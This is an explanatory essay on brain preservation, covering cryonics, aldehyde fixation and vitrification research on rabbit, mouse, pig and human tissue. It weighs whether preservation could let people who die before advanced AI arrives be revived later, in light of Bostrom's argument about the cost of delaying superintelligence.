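# Brain preservation and the chance of later revival for people who die before advanced AI

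## What brain preservation is and why it matters to the pace of AI

Brain preservation means keeping the structure of a person's brain intact after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Its best-known form is cryonics, which stores a body or brain at very low temperature, usually with antifreeze in the tissue to limit ice damage. Newer methods begin with the chemicals pathologists use to stop tissue from decaying. The practice has always been small, but it now bears on the much larger argument about how fast to build advanced AI.

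That argument starts from how many people die. About 63 million people died in 2025, or roughly 170,000 a day, according to Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*. Disease causes nearly nine in ten deaths. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* attributes about 75% of deaths to non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer, 14% to infections and about 4% to accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could find cures for all diseases and reverse ageing. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen. But suppose it will, and governments hold such a system back for a year to make it safer. How many people would die because of the delay?

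How much a delay in advanced AI harms a person depends on whether they live through it. Suppose a delay moves cures from 2035 to 2036. A woman with early Parkinson's disease has a bad year, then gets her cure and the life that follows. Her neighbour, who dies of heart failure in the autumn of 2035, loses the treatment and all the life he would have had after it. That loss is enormous on the assumptions in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), because people whose risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, who may get a better surgeon by waiting but may die first. The comparison counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not defend that as the correct standpoint all things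 considered.

A delay in cures takes their benefit from the people who die between the date when the cures would have come and the date when they do. Someone who dies this week loses nothing if a cure slips from 2035 to 2036, since it would have come too late either way.

Preservation could let some people who would otherwise miss the benefit receive it late. The neighbour could be one of them if his brain keeps its structure through dying and storage, and someone later learns how to restore him. He might wait decades longer than the woman with Parkinson's, because a treatment for heart failure could arrive long before a way to revive anyone. Preservation might also help the person who dies this week, whom no change in the pace of AI can save. How much this matters depends on coverage, the share of dying people who undergo preservation, and on the revival probability, the chance that a preserved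 person eventually comes back. A 2026 proposal to expand preservation, so that fewer lives would be lost by slowing AI, can work only if both numbers are well above zero.

Cryonics organisations hold several hundred people in storage, and none has been revived. Song and Dever state this in *Brain Freeze* (2025) and add that nobody knows how to do it. Aurelia Song has a reason to say otherwise, since she co-founded a preservation company, Nectome. In October 2026, the cryobiologist Igor Artyukhov gave the same verdict on present technology in AiF's *Криобиолог Артюхов рассказал о перспективах оживления замороженных людей* (2026).

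Preservation differs from the suspended animation of science fiction, in which a crew can wake the sleeper at will. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) point out that cryobiologists cannot yet cool and rewarm even a single large organ, such as a heart, and have it work again. They call today's methods "experimental brain preservation", a best effort to keep the right structures, based on current neuroscience, with no proof that it succeeds. This modest description is more telling because several of them work for organisations that promote or provide preservation.

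### Legal death and information-theoretic death

Preservation begins after legal death. Under the *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a model law for the American states, a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", or after irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. According to Pope's *Brain Death Statutes*, 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the Act and the other 16 have similar rules. Doctors use the circulatory and respiratory standard for the great majority of deaths.

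The word "irreversible" is difficult because what doctors can reverse changes over time. *Defining Death*, an online essay by the neuroscientist Andrew McKenzie, notes that cardiopulmonary resuscitation and artificial respiration have already changed what counts as irreversible. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle wanted a definition that would not change with technology. In an article for the magazine *Cryonics* (1994), he proposed the information-theoretic criterion: a person is dead once the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that their original state could not be inferred with any technology, however advanced. Merkle's illustration is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the data remain on the disk, and an engineer could recover them with enough effort. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would make recovery impossible,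 as cremation does for a brain.

Legal death and death by Merkle's criterion can happen at different times. A terminally ill man in Oregon might take a lethal prescription under the state's assisted-dying law. He loses consciousness within a couple of minutes, his breathing and heartbeat stop soon afterwards, and a doctor pronounces him legally dead. But if his brain behaves like the brains of the rats and pigs in Song's experiments, its fine structure is still intact several minutes later, and by Merkle's criterion he has not yet died. Without intervention, his brain will decay until he is dead by both definitions. Death by Merkle's criterion can also come first. Song and Dever describe a man who spent his last week in a coma while one hemisphere of his brain received no blood, so that large parts of it were destroyed before his heart stopped.

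People can survive a pause in brain activity. For certain heart operations, surgeons deliberately cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death* reports recoveries without neurological harm from 18 °C and, in one case, from 9 °C. Song and Dever cite people who fell into cold water, had no heartbeat or brain activity for around 90 minutes, and lost only their memories of the moments just before. These cases are not evidence that anyone can survive fixation or storage in liquid nitrogen, because these patients' own cells restarted.

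Merkle's criterion has two weaknesses. First, nobody can apply it at a bedside, because it depends on what some future technology could infer from damaged tissue. McKenzie and colleagues concede that no one can now say where the line falls between meaningful and futile preservation. They add that survival may come in degrees, with some memories recoverable and others lost. Second, the criterion assumes that a person consists of memories, personality and other psychological traits. McKenzie and colleagues call this the predominant view among philosophers and the public, but anyone who thinks survival requires a continuously living body will reject the criterion and most of what follows from it.

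### The basic terms

Ischemia, the loss of blood flow, deprives brain tissue of oxygen and begins to damage it within minutes, so preservation teams hurry.

Two techniques can halt the decay. Fixation uses chemicals called aldehydes, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, to bind the tissue's proteins to one another so that the structure stops changing. It also ends biological function, and a fixed cell is dead by any current medical standard. Vitrification cools the tissue without letting ice form, since ice tears cells and crushes the connections between them. Technicians first pump an antifreeze, or cryoprotectant, through the blood vessels, a process called perfusion. At a high enough concentration of cryoprotectant, the water in the tissue sets into a glass as it cools instead of forming crystals.

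Both techniques are meant to protect the connectome, the full map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. McKenzie and colleagues think the map alone is probably not enough, and that some of the molecules along these connections, such as ion channels and neurotransmitter receptors, also matter. One proposed use of the map is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to build a computer model of it, then running the model. The main alternative is to repair the preserved tissue itself, molecule by molecule.

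### From 1962 to the present methods

The modern idea dates from 1962, when Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, and Evan Cooper, writing under the name Duhring, each privately published a book about preserving the dead by cold. Karl Werner coined the word "cryonics" three years later, according to McKenzie's *Introduction* to his online essays on the subject. Biologists had already frozen sperm and thawed it alive, and Ettinger thought whole bodies were largely a matter of scale. He expected preservation to become standard care for the dying within about five years. Instead, as Song and Dever recount, amateurs took it up with very little money. The Cryonics Society of California preserved the first person, the psychology professor James Bedford, in 1967, and relied on clients' families to keep paying for refrigeration. Most families stopped after a year or two, the society folded,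 and everyone in its care thawed except Bedford. Alcor, which dates from 1972 and is now the largest cryonics organisation, avoided this problem by taking payment in advance. The cryobiologist Greg Fahy then pioneered vitrification, which brought cryonics closer to storage without ice in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2010 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth and John Smart founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize for preserving a whole connectome. In 2015 Song and Fahy published aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain, then adds cryoprotectant, then vitrifies it. A pig brain preserved this way won the prize for large mammals in 2018. Song's company, Nectome, now sells a fixation-based procedure for people, which Song says in *Less Dead* (2026) can preserve every synapse. So far Nectome offers it only in Oregon, according to the discussion under *Less Dead*.

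### What has to go right

For a preserved person to live again, all of the following must hold:

1. The brain encodes the person in durable structure.
2. Preservation starts before that structure has decayed.
3. The method keeps the structure.
4. Storage lasts until revival.
5. Revival becomes technically possible.
6. Someone actually carries it out.

The evidence that memory depends on durable structure is strongest for long-term memory. Besides the surgical patients, McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments in which roundworms and slices of rabbit brain kept features associated with long-term memory after cryopreservation. Short-term memory probably depends on temporary cell states, and they do not expect current methods to preserve it.

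Informed people disagree most sharply about timing. In Song's rats and mice, perfusion had to begin within 12 minutes of death; after that, parts of the brain's blood supply became blocked and whole regions received no fixative. McKenzie and colleagues think the information itself decays over hours to days, and that future instruments might make it possible to reconstruct structures too degraded for today's microscopes to show. They would therefore hesitate to turn away a late case. Song once held a similar view. Then a mentor of Song's died, and Alcor took several days to recover the body. Song used an electron microscope to examine a different human brain that had waited about as long for fixation. It was full of holes and its synapses were ruined, and Song cancelled an Alcor membership soon afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues could still be right, since their claim is about what could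 be inferred with better instruments. But nobody has yet made such an inference from a brain in that state, so the burden of proof is on those who say it is possible.

The prize-winning pig brain is good evidence that fixation followed by vitrification can preserve a large mammal's connectome when the team controls the conditions. In 2024, McKenzie and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of the same quality in a whole human brain.

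Storing a brain is chemically easy. Song and Dever estimate that a brain in liquid nitrogen takes 48 days to undergo the chemical change that would take one second at ordinary temperature. The main risk is that the institution storing the brain will fail, as happened in California, where clients thawed.

Claims about revival rest mostly on argument. McKenzie and colleagues describe both emulation and molecular repair as highly speculative, and say that the gap between them and present engineering may be impossible to close. The technology also would not revive anyone by itself. In *Revival of Alcor Patients*, Merkle (2018) expects that the cryonics community will have to play a major part in developing the microscopic repair machines that one of these routes needs, which suggests that he does not count on the rest of medicine to develop them unprompted. An advanced AI that could cure most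 diseases might also work out how to revive people, but if AI caused a catastrophe that killed the living, nobody would be left to maintain the storage.

Because every condition must hold, their chances multiply. Even if each one has an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it have held, the overall chance is only about 26%. At 50% each, it is below 2%. The steps also affect one another, since a more powerful revival technology could tolerate worse preservation. Any figure for the chance of revival therefore has to come with its assumptions, because the odds for a person whose brain receives fixative within minutes of a planned death are a poor guide to the odds for someone found two days after a stroke.

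## Vitrifying a brain without chemical fixation

Cryonics organisations usually preserve people without fixation, and for decades they had almost no direct evidence of what this does to a human brain. In Alcor's *Landmark Brain Preservation Research* (2026), a podcast interview, Greg Fahy recalls that a journal editor once invited him to review the science behind cryonics. He agreed, then gave up because he had no data to review. Two papers from early 2026 provide some data. Fahy's group examined the structure of vitrified rabbit and human brain tissue, and a laboratory in Erlangen, Germany, recorded electrical activity in tissue from vitrified mouse brains.

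### The standard procedure

Alcor (2010) describes its procedure as an ideal that many cases will not reach, because a member dies without warning, far from the team or without enough money. In a good case, the team is waiting nearby. Once a doctor has pronounced death, the team begins cooling the patient, injects a blood thinner and starts chest compressions, as Song and Dever describe. The compressions are meant to move cold blood and drugs around the body, not to revive the patient. The team then connects a bypass machine, which takes over the circulation, and washes out the blood.

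The team replaces the blood with a solution designed to keep organs alive near freezing point. Alcor uses one called MHP2, which dates from 1984 experiments in which animals recovered after four hours at 4 °C without blood. If the patient dies outside the continental United States, the team may skip this solution and pump in cryoprotectant on the spot, because the journey to Alcor could take too long.

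Up to this point the procedure should be reversible, at least in principle. Technicians then perfuse the brain with cryoprotectant at rising concentrations. De Wolf and Platt (2019), in *Human Cryopreservation Procedures*, call this the most crucial phase because if it goes badly, ice will damage the brain's fine structure however well the earlier work went. They also concede that nobody can keep the brain viable by present standards from this point on, partly because the cryoprotectant is toxic.

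Technicians then cool the patient rapidly from 0 °C to about −130 °C, as *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* (Best, 2008) recommends, to give ice less time to form. Below that temperature the tissue is a glass, which can crack if its outside contracts faster than its inside, so they cool it more slowly. The patient is stored in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C or in a vapour-cooled unit at about −140 °C. Fahy has found that an organ can reach liquid nitrogen temperature without cracking if it cools very slowly, but it remains under tension and a tap can break it.

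### Ice and glass

As a graduate student, Fahy looked at frozen kidney tissue under an electron microscope and recognised nothing, so he thought he had done the experiment wrong. Ice had opened large cavities, torn cells away from one another and damaged the blood vessels. Gentler freezing later kept many cells in a dog's kidney alive, but the organ was useless. When his group transplanted such a kidney, it stayed pink for a few minutes, then turned dark and produced what looked like whole blood.

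This kind of damage matters even more in a brain. Pichugin, Fahy and Morin (2006), in *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification*, compared frozen and vitrified slices of the hippocampus, a region needed to form memories. The frozen slices were severely damaged, while the vitrified ones mostly looked good to excellent. The vitrified slices' ratio of potassium to sodium, which living cells must work to maintain, was 91% to 108% of that in untreated slices. *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure* (2024), a review of 97 studies, also identifies ice crystals as a particular threat to the shape of brain cells.

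Water molecules have to line up to form ice crystals. Cryoprotectant prevents this by diluting the water, bonding to its molecules and slowing them down. As the temperature falls, the mixture thickens until its molecules no longer have the energy to move past one another. At that point, called the glass transition, the tissue is solid, but its water molecules are still as disordered as in a liquid. Chemical change also nearly stops, because molecules have to move to react.

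Vitrification requires enough cryoprotectant to poison most cells. Fahy's company, 21st Century Medicine, developed a solution called M22 to reduce the harm. It mixes several agents so that each stays at a lower concentration. Some agents also make others less toxic. Formamide, for example, badly damages kidney tissue by itself, but much less when dimethyl sulfoxide is present. M22 also contains synthetic "ice blockers", which attach to ice crystals and stop them growing, much as antifreeze proteins do in polar fish.

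According to Alcor's *Advances in Cryonics Protocols, 1990-2006*, the organisation replaced glycerol with vitrification in late 2000 and announced its use of M22 in October 2005. When a patient was preserved matters, because rabbit brains that Fahy's group perfused with glycerol and slowly froze contained large ice cavities. Mike Darwin, a former president of Alcor, writes in *Decompacting Identity* (2026) that cryoprotection is still suboptimal and that large amounts of ice form in today's patients.

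### Why the brain shrinks

Even when perfusion goes well, the procedure seriously dehydrates the brain. M22 has an osmotic concentration around 100 times that of blood plasma, so it draws water strongly out of tissue. In most organs, the cryoprotectant soon enters the tissue as well. In the brain, it must first cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels, and it does so much more slowly than water leaves. Once across, it also passes through cell membranes more slowly than water leaves the cells.

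As a result, the brain loses at least half its weight and visibly pulls away from the skull. According to McKenzie's *Honey, I shrunk the brain* (2026), practitioners regard this shrinkage as a sign of good perfusion.

Shrinkage may not destroy the information in a brain. Fahy points out that cryobiologists often see cells shrivel in the cold and recover. But if the neurons at both ends of a long fibre shrink, they might pull it apart, and compressed tissue makes this hard to check. According to Cryonics Archive's *Micrographs of Vitrified Brain*, 43 electron micrographs of rabbit cortex, from work published in 2004, show good preservation with some dehydration and no ice damage. McKenzie and colleagues reviewed images of M22-perfused rabbit brains and found them difficult to interpret. An observer could see synapses in such tissue but could not follow a thin fibre from one cell to the next,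 which tracing a connectome requires.

### Rabbit brains and one human brain

In *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, Fahy and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious test of putting the water back and looking again. They perfused one group of rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, vitrified them, rewarmed them and fixed them while they were still full of M22. These brains showed no ice damage. Synapses, mitochondria and some intact-looking membranes were visible, but everything was squeezed together as in the older pictures.

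In other rabbit brains, Fahy and colleagues washed out part of the M22 before fixing the tissue. The abstract doesn't mention vitrifying these brains, so this experiment seems to test the effects of loading and removing M22 without cooling. They report that diluting the M22 to between five and three molar made the brain expand again and restored well-defined anatomy. McKenzie, who reviewed the images, thinks the five-molar tissue still looks quite shrunken. He thinks the three-molar images are probably the best in the paper, because the neurons look more normal and their synapses contain visible vesicles, the packets that hold neurotransmitter. But the cells also have wavy white gaps that he cannot explain, and in places he cannot tell whether he is looking at one fibre or two. He suspects that most of the shrinkage happens at concentrations below about three molar. If so, even these brains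 had regained only a little of their water.

At one molar, where the tissue should have been closest to its normal size, some neurons had burst. Fahy and colleagues attribute this to removing the cryoprotectant too fast, so that water rushed into cells still full of it. They say they have since solved this by adding substances to the wash that balance the osmotic pressure, and that the structure now survives even when they remove all the M22. This is the paper's most important claim for judging whether the connectome survives, but the paper contains no data for it and instead cites a manuscript in preparation by Fahy's colleague Spindler.

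The human tissue came from Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing who died of pancreatic cancer in 2014, at 73. He had made no arrangements for preservation and had no money for it, so Alcor took him on as a research case. He is a co-author at his own request. Alcor helped to fund the work and two of its staff are also authors, but it deserves credit for letting outsiders see results that could have embarrassed it.

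Coles's brain was a hard test because he had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and his brain then spent three hours cold and without blood flow before perfusion began. After perfusion with M22, the team took small samples of his cortex, plunged them into liquid nitrogen and kept them there for four years. No ice formed in them during cooling or warming. Fahy says his laboratory could not make the samples freeze, so the solution had evidently soaked into those parts of the brain.

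Under the electron microscope, samples fixed in full-strength M22 looked dark and dehydrated, with mostly intact cells and synapses. When the group diluted the M22 in other samples to 75% or 66% before fixing them, neurons that had shrunk into balls regained their usual pyramid shape. Fahy argues that their membranes must still work as barriers, because a cell with holes in it would not swell when the surrounding solution was diluted. That is a fair inference about the cell bodies, but the group examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot resolve the finest fibres or show whether a synapse is intact. Nobody has yet published an image of human brain tissue, vitrified without fixation and then rehydrated, that is clear enough to trace the connections.

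Alcor meant to cool the rest of Coles's brain slowly to −140 °C, but staff neglected the system and the brain cooled to −146 °C. They saw no cracks on its surface, but nobody can now check this because a computer failure destroyed their photographs. The brain was also outside the skull, and Fahy allows that contact with bone might make cracks more likely.

Fahy thinks the results remove the main argument for fixation, which was that nobody could be sure of preserving structure without it. McKenzie, who has advocated fixation, calls the paper an important step forward but says it leaves the key uncertainties open. He wants Fahy's group to trace connections in randomly chosen parts of a fully rehydrated brain. McKenzie is right about the published evidence. It shows that many membranes and synapses survive vitrification, even in a brain whose perfusion was delayed for hours. But nobody has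 shown, in any animal, that vitrification alone leaves a brain traceable, meaning that an observer can follow each synapse back to its neurons in three-dimensional electron microscope images. The pig brain that won the 2018 prize met that standard after aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation.

### Electrical activity in vitrified mouse tissue

*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vitrified brain tissue would work again. The team cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the brains of adult mice and soaked them in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, up to 59% weight by volume. They then laid the slices on a copper cylinder chilled with liquid nitrogen, which cooled them at about 130 °C per second. The slices stayed cold for ten minutes to seven days. The team then rewarmed them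 at about 80 °C per second in a weaker cryoprotectant solution and washed the chemicals out in steps.

The slices recovered with some impairment, consuming about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue. Slices exposed to the same chemicals without vitrification showed nearly as large a drop, so the cryoprotectant caused most of it and the deep cold added little. Neurons fired and signals crossed the synapses, though the response to the strongest stimulation was weaker than normal in one of the two pathways tested.

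The vitrified slices still showed long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after a burst of activity. Many neuroscientists think the brain learns partly by this process. In one hippocampal pathway, responses an hour after the burst were 158% of their starting level in fresh slices and 138% in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. In a second pathway, the vitrified slices showed more potentiation than the fresh ones, 148% compared with 125%. Potentiation needs working receptors and a living cell on each side of the synapse, so badly damaged tissue probably could not produce it.

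Whole brains were much harder to preserve than slices. German and colleagues first perfused them with gradually stronger cryoprotectant, as they had done with slices, but the brains shrank to 44.5% of their normal mass and gave no synaptic response. The team then alternated full-strength cryoprotectant with a solution that let water back in. Too many cycles made the brain swell fatally when they washed the cryoprotectant out, so they settled on a compromise that left it at about 70% of normal mass. They opened the skull, vitrified the brain in place and stored it at −140 °C for up to eight days. Average cooling and rewarming rates were at least 2.45 °C and 4.11 °C per second.

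One attempt in three worked. The others failed because the solution had not spread well enough or because the tissue showed no electrical activity. In the successful cases, the team sliced the rewarmed brain and found long-term potentiation similar to that in fresh tissue, although a briefer form of synaptic change was much weaker than normal. German and colleagues acknowledge that discarding brains with no electrical activity biases these figures towards the best cases.

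No mouse woke up, and German stresses in Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep* (2026) that his group recovered only brain slices. Slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway, so the group could observe them only for hours and would have missed damage that takes days to kill a cell. The mice had also been healthy, unlike most people who die. Potentiation after rewarming shows that a synapse can still change, but not that it has kept the changes it underwent during the animal's life.

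Even so, the result is an advance. In IFLScience's *Can Cryopreserved Brains Be Brought Back* (2026), the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston calls it the first recovery of electrical function from a vitrified brain. Japanese researchers had reported some activity in cat brains after years at −20 °C, but they had frozen the brains rather than vitrifying them, and the work remains controversial. Fahy says his own group obtained perfect long-term potentiation from vitrified slices of rabbit hippocampus in 2012. He also says German's mouse brains were small enough to allow shortcuts that would fail in a large animal.

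The mouse experiments also bear on current cryonics practice. A mouse brain at about 70% of its normal mass could recover some function, but one below 45% could not. Cryonics patients with "good" perfusion have brains at half their normal weight or less, closer to the mouse brains that did not recover. German and colleagues warn against maximising dehydration and cite de Wolf and Platt's manual among the works their warning applies to. That much dehydration may still leave the brain's structure readable, but a human brain is unlikely to work again on its own afterwards.

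### Rewarming something as large as a human brain

A vitrified brain can still freeze while it warms up. Microscopic seeds of ice form most easily at very low temperatures, where they hardly grow, and crystals grow fastest in warmer tissue, not far below the melting point. A cooling brain passes through this warmer range before many seeds have formed, but by the time a rewarming brain reaches it, more seeds are present and can grow. This is partly why *Bringing organ scale cryopreservation into existence*, a podcast post about the company Until Labs, describes rewarming as arguably harder than freezing.

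Rewarming thin slices quickly can prevent ice from forming. At 59% cryoprotectant, German and colleagues saw no ice in slices that they rewarmed quickly and some ice in slices that they rewarmed slowly. Raising the concentration to 65% prevented ice even during slow rewarming, but it was also much more toxic to cells. Tissue exposed to it consumed less than half the normal amount of oxygen.

This trade-off is easy to manage in small pieces of tissue. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) reports near-normal electrical activity in organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human brain tissue, after vitrification and rewarming. In a large organ, heat has to travel farther inward from the surface. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, some 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, which makes it about 14 times as wide. Heat would take about 200 times as long to reach the middle,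 because the time grows with the square of the width. At a little over 4 °C per second, a mouse brain warms by 130 °C in about half a minute. A human brain warmed in the same way would need almost two hours. During that time, ice could grow in the middle while warm cryoprotectant poisoned the outside, and the temperature difference could crack the glass between them.

German and colleagues say that their methods already operate close to the largest workable size, and that larger systems may need to be heated throughout their volume at once. Some laboratories do this by perfusing an organ with magnetic nanoparticles, which heat up in an alternating magnetic field, and others use radio waves. A group at the University of Minnesota used nanoparticles to rewarm vitrified rat kidneys, and all five worked after transplantation. Fahy says that a rabbit lived in excellent health for almost two years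 on a kidney that his group had vitrified. Nobody has shown that a whole human brain works after being rewarmed this way. Local damage is also more serious in a brain than in a kidney, because a patch of dead tissue that only reduces a kidney's output could destroy part of a person's memory.

Thorough perfusion might make the heating problem easier. The samples from Coles's brain formed no ice on warming, which suggests that a brain full of M22 could be warmed more slowly. Toxicity would then be the main obstacle. Fahy says that pig brains remain viable after two-molar M22, but that five molar severely reduces their viability. Vitrification needs more than five molar. His group plans to work upwards from the lower concentrations, as it did with kidneys, and to open the blood-brain barrier so that the brain shrinks less.

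### What an unfixed brain could keep

If these problems were solved, doctors could rewarm an unfixed brain and it could resume working with its own cells, as a transplanted kidney does. They would still have to cure whatever killed the patient, but they would not have to rebuild the brain molecule by molecule or run a computer model of it. A fixed brain could not be revived this way, so Fahy asks why anyone would settle for fixation if viability were available.

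He also thinks fixation might destroy information that nobody yet knows to look for. His example is protein kinase C, an enzyme that moves to a neuron's membrane during learning and changes how the cell responds. An electron microscope image of a fixed brain would not show the enzyme's location. This is more a limitation of the microscope than of fixation, because aldehydes bind many proteins in place and a better instrument might find them. The stronger scientific argument for an unfixed brain is that researchers can rewarm it and test its behaviour, and if it works, they don't have to guess which molecules mattered.

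People vitrified today do not have this advantage. By de Wolf and Platt's own account, these people's brains stop being viable during the procedure, so revival would depend on repairing or reading damaged tissue, much as it would after fixation. No one yet knows whether better vitrification can preserve a mammal's memories, but Fahy's group has proposed an experiment to find out. Researchers have taught brain cells in a dish to play the video game Pong. Fahy wants to train such cells, vitrify them, warm them and see whether they can still play.

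## Damage between dying and the start of preservation

Fixation and vitrification both deliver chemicals through the brain's blood vessels. A technician can pump solution into an artery in the neck, but it reaches a neuron only if the capillaries nearby are open, and these begin to close soon after death. In animals this happens within minutes, so the quality of a preserved brain depends heavily on how the person died and on who was there to start the procedure.

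### How the vessels close

The brain holds almost no reserve of oxygen, so a person loses consciousness within seconds of the heart stopping. Brain cells then run out of the energy they use to pump out sodium. Salt and water flow in, and the cells swell.

*Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) reviews the changes in the brain after circulation stops. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain, starts moving into the tissue after two or three minutes, and the flow peaks at around seven minutes. Much of the fluid collects in astrocytes, support cells whose branches wrap around the capillaries, and the swollen branches squeeze the capillaries. The blood inside the vessels clots, and pericytes, muscle-like cells in the capillary walls, contract. Later the walls begin to leak, so fluid pumped into an artery can escape into the tissue and make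 the swelling worse.

After blood flow stops, small vessels can stay blocked even when pressure in the arteries is restored, which doctors call "no-reflow". They see it after strokes and heart attacks, when reopening a large artery sometimes fails to bring blood back to the tissue beyond it. Some older studies found perfusion of the brain already worsening five minutes after death. No-reflow also develops unevenly, and in rabbits, after 10 to 15 minutes without blood flow, some patches of brain failed to fill at all while the tissue beside them filled normally.

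People who die slowly may already have damaged blood vessels by the time they die. Someone whose organs are failing can spend days with low blood pressure and too little oxygen, as the vessels become inflamed, clots form and the blood-brain barrier weakens. Garrood and colleagues therefore expect such a brain to perfuse worse than the brain of someone who died suddenly, even if both wait equally long after death. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) add in a companion study, *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, that a patient's condition before death often affects the tissue more than the delay afterwards. McKenzie notes in *Honey, I shrunk the brain* that two days of dying had already injured Stephen Coles's brain.

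### Failed perfusion and lost structure

The synapses around a blocked capillary are probably still there fifteen minutes after death, but preservation chemicals cannot reach them through that capillary to stop the decay. If the team uses fixative, that patch of brain stays unfixed and its own enzymes keep digesting it. If the team uses only cryoprotectant, the patch receives none and ice forms there during cooling.

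The brain's structure decays more slowly, over hours and days, and faster in warm tissue than in cold. The 18th-century anatomist William Hunter advised his colleagues to start perfusing a body within eight hours of death in summer and within 24 in winter. He was preparing bodies for anatomical study, which is far less demanding than keeping synapses intact.

Keeping the vessels open, or reopening them, would gain some of that time. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) reviews possible methods, including drugs that prevent or dissolve clots, drugs that widen vessels, detergents, cooling and better control of pressure. Many could help, but each could also harm the tissue. For example, a detergent might clear a clot but also strip the fatty membranes that someone would later need to trace.

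Limited evidence suggests that small vessels can recover. Pig brains have regained circulation and some cellular activity hours after slaughter when supplied with an oxygen-carrying blood substitute, though the researchers had flushed the vessels soon after death. *Why This Biotech Company Is Keeping Bodiless Human Brains Alive* (Prada, 2026) describes a company that connects donated human brains to pumps within hours of death. Neither case shows that preservative solution can reach every part of a brain after such a delay, as preserving a whole connectome requires.

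Immersion avoids the blood vessels. A pathologist removes the brain and puts it in a container of fixative, which soaks in from the surface. Clots can't block the fixative, but it moves slowly through something as thick as a human brain, and the middle continues to decay until the fixative reaches it.

### The pig experiments and the twelve-minute limit

The pig whose preserved brain won the 2018 prize was unconscious but alive when Song connected its arteries to the pumps, so fixative replaced the blood in its brain almost immediately. Doing this to a person is illegal. Song spent years adapting the method to start after death, and posted the results in March 2026 with Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel in a preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*.

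Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) describes how a team flushed the blood from a pig's brain after its heart stopped, pumped in fixative and then added cryoprotectant. When the team started soon enough, electron microscopy showed intact membranes and mitochondria and clearly defined synapses, and the researchers could follow nerve fibres through three-dimensional images. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, describes one pig on which the surgery took four and a half minutes. She says the results "appear traceable", and her caution is appropriate because nobody can yet image a whole pig brain at that resolution.

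The three researchers put the limit at about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest. Song compares two of their light-microscope images, one of a well-preserved brain and one of a brain full of white gaps, which she takes as strong evidence that it perfused badly. The delays before preservation differed by only a few minutes. The brain with the gaps seems to be the one whose preservation started at around 18 minutes, a figure from press coverage quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026).

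These numbers come from very few animals. A critic in the discussion under *Less Dead* counts five pigs. The first two failed because someone had misplaced a tube, and the other three succeeded, the last of them after a 14-minute delay. If that count is right, any late failure among the five also involved a misplaced tube, so delay may not have been the only problem. The critic adds that the preprint contains no quantitative measure of quality and comes from people with an obvious conflict of interest. Both complaints are fair, but the researchers who found patchy perfusion in rabbits after 10 to 15 minutes did so in the 1960s, long before Nectome existed, and their result supports much the same limit. A cutoff somewhere between 10 and 20 minutes looks well supported for a warm brain with no circulation, though there is much less evidence that it falls at 14.

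Nectome keeps to the 12-minute limit from Song's rodent experiments. Commenting as aurelia, Song writes that half the brain fails to perfuse after 16 minutes, but that at 12 minutes it perfuses well and remains traceable, though it shows some signs of oxygen starvation. The limit is also slightly below the pig result. Within those 12 minutes, a doctor has to confirm death and surgeons have to reach the arteries. If the surgery takes four and a half minutes, as it did in the pig, seven and a half remain for everything else. Song's team practised on pig carcasses until they could finish in under ten minutes, but an operation that long would leave only about two minutes for the rest.

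The limit also assumes a quick death in which breathing fails, so the brain has a good blood supply until near the end. It comes from animals, and as of March 2026, the human brain that Song had preserved best had gone far longer than 12 minutes before preservation began.

A limit measured in animals left warm and without circulation does not apply directly to cryonics patients, because their teams cool them and use chest compressions. Samples from Coles's cortex contained enough cryoprotectant to prevent ice, even though his brain had spent three hours cold and without blood flow. The samples were too small to show whether the rest of his brain was perfused equally well.

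### The rat demonstration

Andrew Critch, a cofounder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends philanthropic grants, visited Nectome's laboratory in Vancouver, Washington, to decide whether to support its grant application. He watched Song give a rat a blood thinner and then a simulated assisted death. She waited five minutes after its heart stopped, about as long as surgery on a pig or a person would take. She then spent nine hours washing out the blood, fixing the brain and slowly raising the concentration of cryoprotectant.

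Song then made the test harder by cutting the brain in two and leaving one half overnight in an oven at 60 °C, which she reckons is equivalent to at least a week at room temperature. She put the other half in cold storage. The next day they sliced both halves. Critch chose four slices from each at random and had an electron microscopy laboratory in Berkeley image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that the brain was traceable and that the two halves had survived almost equally well. He recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has received.

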